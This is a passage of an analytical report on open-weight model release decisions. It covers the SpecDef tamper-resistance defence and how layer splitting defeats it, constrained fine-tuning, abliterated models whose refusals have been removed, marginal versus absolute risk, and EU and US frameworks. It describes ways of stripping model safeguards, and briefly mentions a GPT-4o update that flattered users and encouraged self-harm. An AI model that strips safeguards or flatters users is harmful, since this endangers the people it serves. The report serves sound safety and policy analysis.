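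SpecDef, the defense that Rosati and colleagues built on this idea, greatly increases how far a model's weight matrices can stretch their input and adds layers that cancel the effect. They applied it to five layers of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with a multiplier of 10,000. At every learning rate they tried, biology training then ruined the model's ability to write before it could restore the unlearned knowledge. They needed a multiplier of one million to block training on harmful answers just as reliably. Before any attack, the defense barely changed the model's scores on general tests.

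SpecDef blocks useful fine-tuning along with harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to release a model's weights. If the multiplier is too small, the larger gradients can also speed up an attack.

It also fails against an attacker who understands it. In the example, the attacker could simply set p and q back to 1, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge SpecDef's added layers in a similar way. They also prove a more general result. Suppose the model has n layers and the defender has raised the largest stretch of any layer to M. By splitting each layer into k layers, the attacker can reduce the largest stretch to

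**M^(1/k), with at most (k − 1) · n additional layers.**

If M is 1,000,000, splitting each layer into three reduces the largest stretch to 100. The defender could square M with no extra work, but the attacker would then only have to double k.

The test of SpecDef used a model with 360 million parameters. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed the model's safeguard. With SpecDef applied to all layers and a multiplier of ten million, the attacker had to make the defended model about ten times larger. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might deter a casual user, but it would hardly slow a determined attacker.

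Under standard assumptions about the network and its inputs, Rosati and colleagues show that changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit, so every defense that relies on unlimited curvature can be undone this way. But they did not prove that tamper resistance is impossible in general. Rearranging layers cannot supply facts that a model never learned, so the theorem doesn't cover the main obstacle that filtering creates. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the training needed to overcome that obstacle, so the evidence that filtered models resist tampering is still only experimental.

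### Constraints that a fine-tuning service can enforce

A service that runs the training can limit how much safety a model loses while it learns from a customer's data. The usual approach is to limit the average loss on a set of safety examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a safe answer. For example i, the loss of safety is

**Δᵢ = log P₀(safe answer) − log P(safe answer),**

where P₀ is the probability before fine-tuning and P is the probability afterwards.

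A small average can hide serious failures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 safety examples, 920 don't change and 80 have a Δ of 1.25. The average is only 0.1, but on those 80 prompts the safe answer has become about 3.5 times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab, in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose limiting the share of examples that get noticeably worse:

**(share of safety examples with Δᵢ > τ) ≤ α.**

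With the paper's settings, this chance constraint allows at most 5% of safety examples (α) to exceed the threshold of 0.1 (τ). The model in the example fails because 8% of its safety examples exceed it.

The share of examples above the threshold jumps whenever an example crosses it, so training can't follow its gradient. The method instead limits the average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), which is always at least as large as that share. With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, this simplifies to ten times the average of max(Δᵢ, 0), so keeping it below 5% means keeping the average of max(Δᵢ, 0) below 0.005. The method therefore still limits an average, but the limit is very strict, and improvements on some prompts can't make up for losses on others. A rare catastrophe is still possible, because if 999 out of 1,000 examples got no worse, the last one could have a Δ of just under 5, which would make its safe answer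 about 150 times less likely.

At each step, the trainer calculates the ordinary update from the customer's data. If that update would use up the safety allowance too quickly, the trainer changes it just enough to prevent this. The proof that the model stays within the limit assumes exact calculations over the whole safety set. In practice, the trainer estimates the constraint from small batches, so the model can exceed the limit by chance, although a safety margin makes this less likely. The method roughly doubles the time per step.

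The experiments used three models and 5,000 safety examples. The customer's data had 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows the results when the other half were school math problems. The harm rate is the share of 700 new harmful prompts for which an automated judge classified the model's response as unsafe.

| Model | Harm rate before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning | Math accuracy: before / ordinary / constrained |
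|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% / 63.3% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% / 30.0% / 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% / 35.5% / 26.8% |

The method kept harm close to its starting level in all three models, but for two of them the customer lost much of the benefit of fine-tuning. When the smaller Qwen model learned to classify film reviews with this method, raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 50% increased its harm rate only from 31.1% to 34.0%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

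The constraint is relative to the starting model, so it can't make an unsafe model safe. The Llama model responded unsafely to more than three-quarters of the harmful prompts before training on the customer's data, and the method preserved that behavior. The method also didn't fully control the worst responses. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the judge's harm scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86 after the mathematics training, although this figure varied considerably between runs.

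The guarantee covers only the probability of the stored safe answers in the 5,000 safety examples. It doesn't cover new prompts or what the model writes. The results on new prompts are encouraging, but those prompts, the safety examples and the harmful training data all came from the same collection, BeaverTails. A malicious customer could look for data that damages behavior the safety examples don't cover, such as honesty, and the constraint would not detect the damage.

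## Which release decisions can a bound support?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have three kinds of evidence about fine-tuning, each of which can justify only some conclusions.

| Evidence | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | Not relying on the safeguard that the attack removed | How much more damage a better attack would do |
| A failed search | A claim about attackers with a similar budget and similar tools | What better-equipped attackers could do |
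| A certificate | A claim about one training procedure and one limit on poisoned data | What happens when someone else runs the training |

None of this evidence gives the probability or the size of harm in the real world. Suppose n people seriously attempt some kind of attack, each has a probability q of succeeding, and each success does damage L. Then

**expected harm = n · q · L.**

Fine-tuning experiments give a developer only indirect evidence about q. A model that answers 75% of biology questions correctly doesn't give its user a 75% chance of making a weapon. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do harm, and the damage depends partly on defenses such as hospitals and software updates.

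Extensive testing may not even settle what a model can do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at length and still could not confidently rule out that it would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

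### A safety argument for releasing the weights

Writing out the whole argument for a release shows where each kind of evidence fits. For example, a developer might argue that releasing a model's weights would not create an unacceptable risk of biological attacks. The developer assumes that the model's refusals will not last, so they don't use its refusal rate as evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it |
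|---|---|
| 1. Someone will remove the model's refusals and share the result. | Successful attacks, and counts of modified models online |
| 2. Even after training by an attacker with a stated budget, the model gives no more than a stated amount of help. | A failed search with at least that budget |
| 3. Attackers with more resources would gain little from the model and would not publish a more dangerous version. | Research on who the attackers are and what they can already do |
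| 4. The stated amount of help keeps expected harm below the developer's limit. | Trials with human novices, records of real attacks, expert judgment |
| 5. Premises 2 to 4 will stay true for as long as people use the weights. | Forecasts, and a safety margin |

A certificate could support the premise that poisoning up to a stated number of examples in the developer's own fine-tuning data could not have made the model produce a specified harmful output, but it supports none of the premises above.

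The argument needs all five premises, but fine-tuning experiments provide evidence mainly about the first two. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the last four, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 66% confident that all four are true.

The budget in premise 2 should be larger than most developers would first assume. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. They point out that ordinary users don't have to modify a model themselves, because a stronger group can do it and publish the result. The search should therefore match what the strongest group likely to publish a modified version could do, even if the people who eventually misuse it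 have no money or skill. METR gives the example of a biotechnology start-up that publishes its retrained model.

### Do people really remove the refusals?

The first premise is easy to test because many people share modified models openly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (altered by refusal ablation). In May, the radio station WYSU (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of modified open-weight models, examined 8,608 repositories.

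Many of the entries in these counts could be copies or compressed versions of the same few models. The uploaders also choose the tags, and a tag doesn't prove that the change worked or that the model can still do anything difficult. But the pilot of a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models, according to a commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

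People also modify new and powerful models. GLM-5.3, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in August 2026, is one of the best open-weight models at hacking. Stokel-Walker found several modified versions of it, and the creator of one claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. A developer should treat premise 1 as practically certain for any model that many people want to use. Perhaps nobody would modify an obscure model, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because removing the refusals from Kimi K2.5 was so quick and cheap.

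Hosting sites can make modified models harder to find. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, but it left similar models up. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, sees a real difference between criminals having to remove the safeguards themselves and a site offering the result to everyone. Stricter hosting rules might therefore reduce the number of attempts, n, although they can't recall copies already downloaded.

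Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That is a fair objection to treating the number of modified models as a measure of harm. Premise 1 is only that the refusals will be gone, and premises 2 to 4 cover whether the answers are dangerous.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Premise 4 requires a limit, and developers disagree about what it should apply to. Absolute risk is all the harm to expect once the model is available. Marginal risk is the part that would not have happened without the release:

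**marginal risk = n₁ · q₁ · L − n₀ · q₀ · L,**

where the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the world with and without the release. Suppose 20 groups would attempt an attack either way, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the marginal risk is 0.1 attacks. If the model is also so easy to use that ten more groups try, the expected number is 0.45 and the marginal risk is 0.25.

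A model can add risk by being easier to use, even if it is no more capable than its rivals. When Thinking Machines assessed Inkling, it considered whether the model's accessibility, ease of customization or ability to handle images and sound would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. The company said it is important, but not sufficient, to find that a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities.

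The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is that if people already have equally capable models, withholding a new one would prevent almost no harm and give up the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues list many such benefits, including independent checks of the developer's claims, safety research that needs access to the weights, and use where private data must stay on site. Defenders can also run the model on their own systems to find flaws.

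The case against judging a release by what it adds is that the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports a test in which Anthropic had models try to build working exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview had 56 successes, so GLM-5.3 adds nothing compared with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so most attackers could not use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 was a substantial step beyond the models attackers could already download.

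A sensible baseline includes only what the relevant attackers can get, so a closed model counts only to the extent that they could bypass its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison, but others can check the GLM-5.3 half because that model's weights are public.

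A marginal test also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone else. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any other company could release a model with the same hacking ability and truthfully report almost no marginal risk.

Absolute limits avoid this problem, but they require an estimate of real harm that nobody can make with much confidence. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious actors can do. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, replied in October that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about the long-term risk, because attackers rarely announce which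 model they used and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and trace a serious attack.

### Ten small steps

Marginal tests are weakest when many releases follow one another. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60% on a test of dangerous skills, and every developer lets a new model score at most 5 points above the best one available. If each of the next ten releases scores 3 points above the last, all ten pass, and the best available score rises to 90%.

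The effect on real attacks could be even more lopsided. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, and the test score is the chance of getting each step right. The chance of completing the attack is then the score raised to the tenth power.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original baseline | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 60% | | | 0.6% |
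| 1st | 63% | 3 points | 3 points | 1.0% |
| 2nd | 66% | 3 points | 6 points | 1.6% |
| 5th | 75% | 3 points | 15 points | 5.6% |
| 7th | 81% | 3 points | 21 points | 12.2% |
| 10th | 90% | 3 points | 30 points | 34.9% |

The first release raises the chance of a completed attack by about 0.4 percentage points. The tenth raises it by 10 percentage points, although its gain on the test is the same three points. That gain is also within the margin of error of many tests, so each developer could honestly report no significant difference from existing models.

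Comparing every release with the original baseline would limit the total increase. With the same 5-point allowance, the second release would fail. An absolute limit of 80% would stop the seventh. Tse and colleagues tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the release threshold, but they don't set a fixed baseline or say how much total growth is too much.

One developer's restraint often achieves little because a competitor soon releases something similar, but the delay still has some value. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3's weights became public in late August. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they credit the restriction with giving defenders a head start.

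Marginal comparisons are a reasonable basis for releasing models whose abilities are far below the dangerous range. For models closer to that range, a developer also needs an absolute limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases something.

### Access that a provider can revoke

A fine-tuning service can release a model on weaker evidence because it can correct a mistake. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way and which was downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

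Suppose a newly discovered dataset makes a model cause the same amount of harm each week. If the provider of a fine-tuning service blocks the dataset after four weeks, the harm stops. With open weights, the provider can't block it, so after two years the total harm is 26 times what the service allowed and still growing. When a search finds no harmful dataset, a service provider needs that conclusion to hold only until the next round of testing, but for open weights it has to hold against every attack developed later.

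Revoking access works best against harms that build up over time, such as fraud or repeated hacking. It does much less against a single catastrophe, and it can't take back dangerous instructions that a customer has already read. It also works only if the provider notices the problem, and the auditing agent tested by Egler and colleagues missed many attacks. Even a banned customer can return under another name. A service whose model could help with a biological weapon therefore needs strong evidence before it opens, much as an open-weight release does.

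A model can be released in several stages between closed and open weights. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with monitored access for a limited group, moves to wider access and hosted fine-tuning, and ends with releasing the weights if the evidence supports it. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial reason to favor the middle stages, but it concedes that fine-tuning access permits more misuse than ordinary access.

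Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for Z.ai, write that selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and finally the company released the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks gives defenders little time to repair their systems, and the safeguards were still easy to bypass afterwards.

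A staged release reduces risk only if the developer is willing to stop when a stage goes badly. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 proposal for tiered release, would tie openness to "demonstrated safety", but a search that fails to find damage can't demonstrate safety.

### How a bound ages

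A successful attack on a fixed set of weights stays valid indefinitely, as does a mathematical proof, although the proof's assumption about the number of poisoned examples may become unrealistic. Developers rely most on the conclusion that attackers with a certain budget could not make the model dangerous, and that conclusion weakens with time.

Part of the reason is that training gets cheaper. If its price halves every year, an attack that costs $1 million today will cost $125,000 in three years. Expertise also becomes easier to get. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss was held back mainly by a lack of experience and data, and AI agents can now supply some of both. Removing refusals took specialist knowledge until people packaged the method into simple tools, which helps explain the tenfold rise in abliterated models since 2024.

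Better software for running a model can make it more dangerous even if nobody changes its weights. For example, a model that fails at hacking because it uses its tools badly may succeed when the software manages those tools for it.

A developer could allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose the limit on a test is 75 points, the fine-tuned model scores 66, and better attacks raise the score people can get from the same weights by about 4 points a year. The 9-point margin would last a little over two years. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that rate, but developers could estimate it by attacking their old open-weight models again every year with the latest methods. This would cost little compared with training a new model.

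Marginal comparisons also go out of date because the baseline changes, and one made in January may no longer hold by summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

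Some of the changes make a release less risky. Defenders may fix the weaknesses that a model could exploit, and once newer models are available, releasing it may add little risk. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today could become safe to release later. The developer can wait for such changes before publishing the weights, but once it has published them, it can't take them back if later changes raise the risk.

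### What current frameworks require for fine-tuned versions

The most detailed instructions come from Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint project of Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI. They ask developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, and to set lower capability thresholds than for closed models. Each model then goes into one of three zones:

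- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without refusals or with malicious fine-tuning, so the developer can release the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line defined for a particular danger, so the developer suspends the release.

This is the right test for open weights, but Tse and colleagues overrate the evidence for passing it. They write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behavior. A simulated fine-tuning attack does usually give a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve, as Che and colleagues found, but it gives only a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve. A developer who mistakes that for an upper bound could classify a yellow or red model as green. The framework's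 triggers for repeating the tests also include changes to the model or the way it is released, but not the discovery of a better attack.

Zhang's taxonomy deals with the earlier step of describing the attacker before testing begins. The description covers six attributes: technical sophistication, subject knowledge, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers register before a trial. Writing the description in advance would prevent a developer from running a weak search and then deciding that only weak attackers matter. Zhang leaves acceptable risk and staged release to others.

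The EU's code of practice has the most legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act, which apply to the most advanced models whether or not their weights are open. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the most relevant rule: evaluators must use methods, such as fine-tuning, that match the abilities of potential misusers. A company that tested only the released version of an open-weight model would have trouble meeting that standard.

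Under the code, companies largely set the limit themselves, writing and justifying their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that these criteria must include safety margins. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the code's examples of safety measures include giving registered users access first and widening access after successful monitoring.

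Under the EU rules, as Tse and colleagues describe them, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become legally responsible as its provider. That could cover the biotechnology start-up in METR's example. But the rules are unlikely to restrain an anonymous uploader, so the original developer still has to plan for modified versions that no provider will take responsibility for.

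In the United States, the standards institute NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse, and its testing center, CAISI, assesses open-weight models after release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, 22 days after the weights came out. It found that the model's hacking abilities were similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Testers can use such results to warn defenders and inform the next release, but the results come too late to affect the decision to release the tested model.
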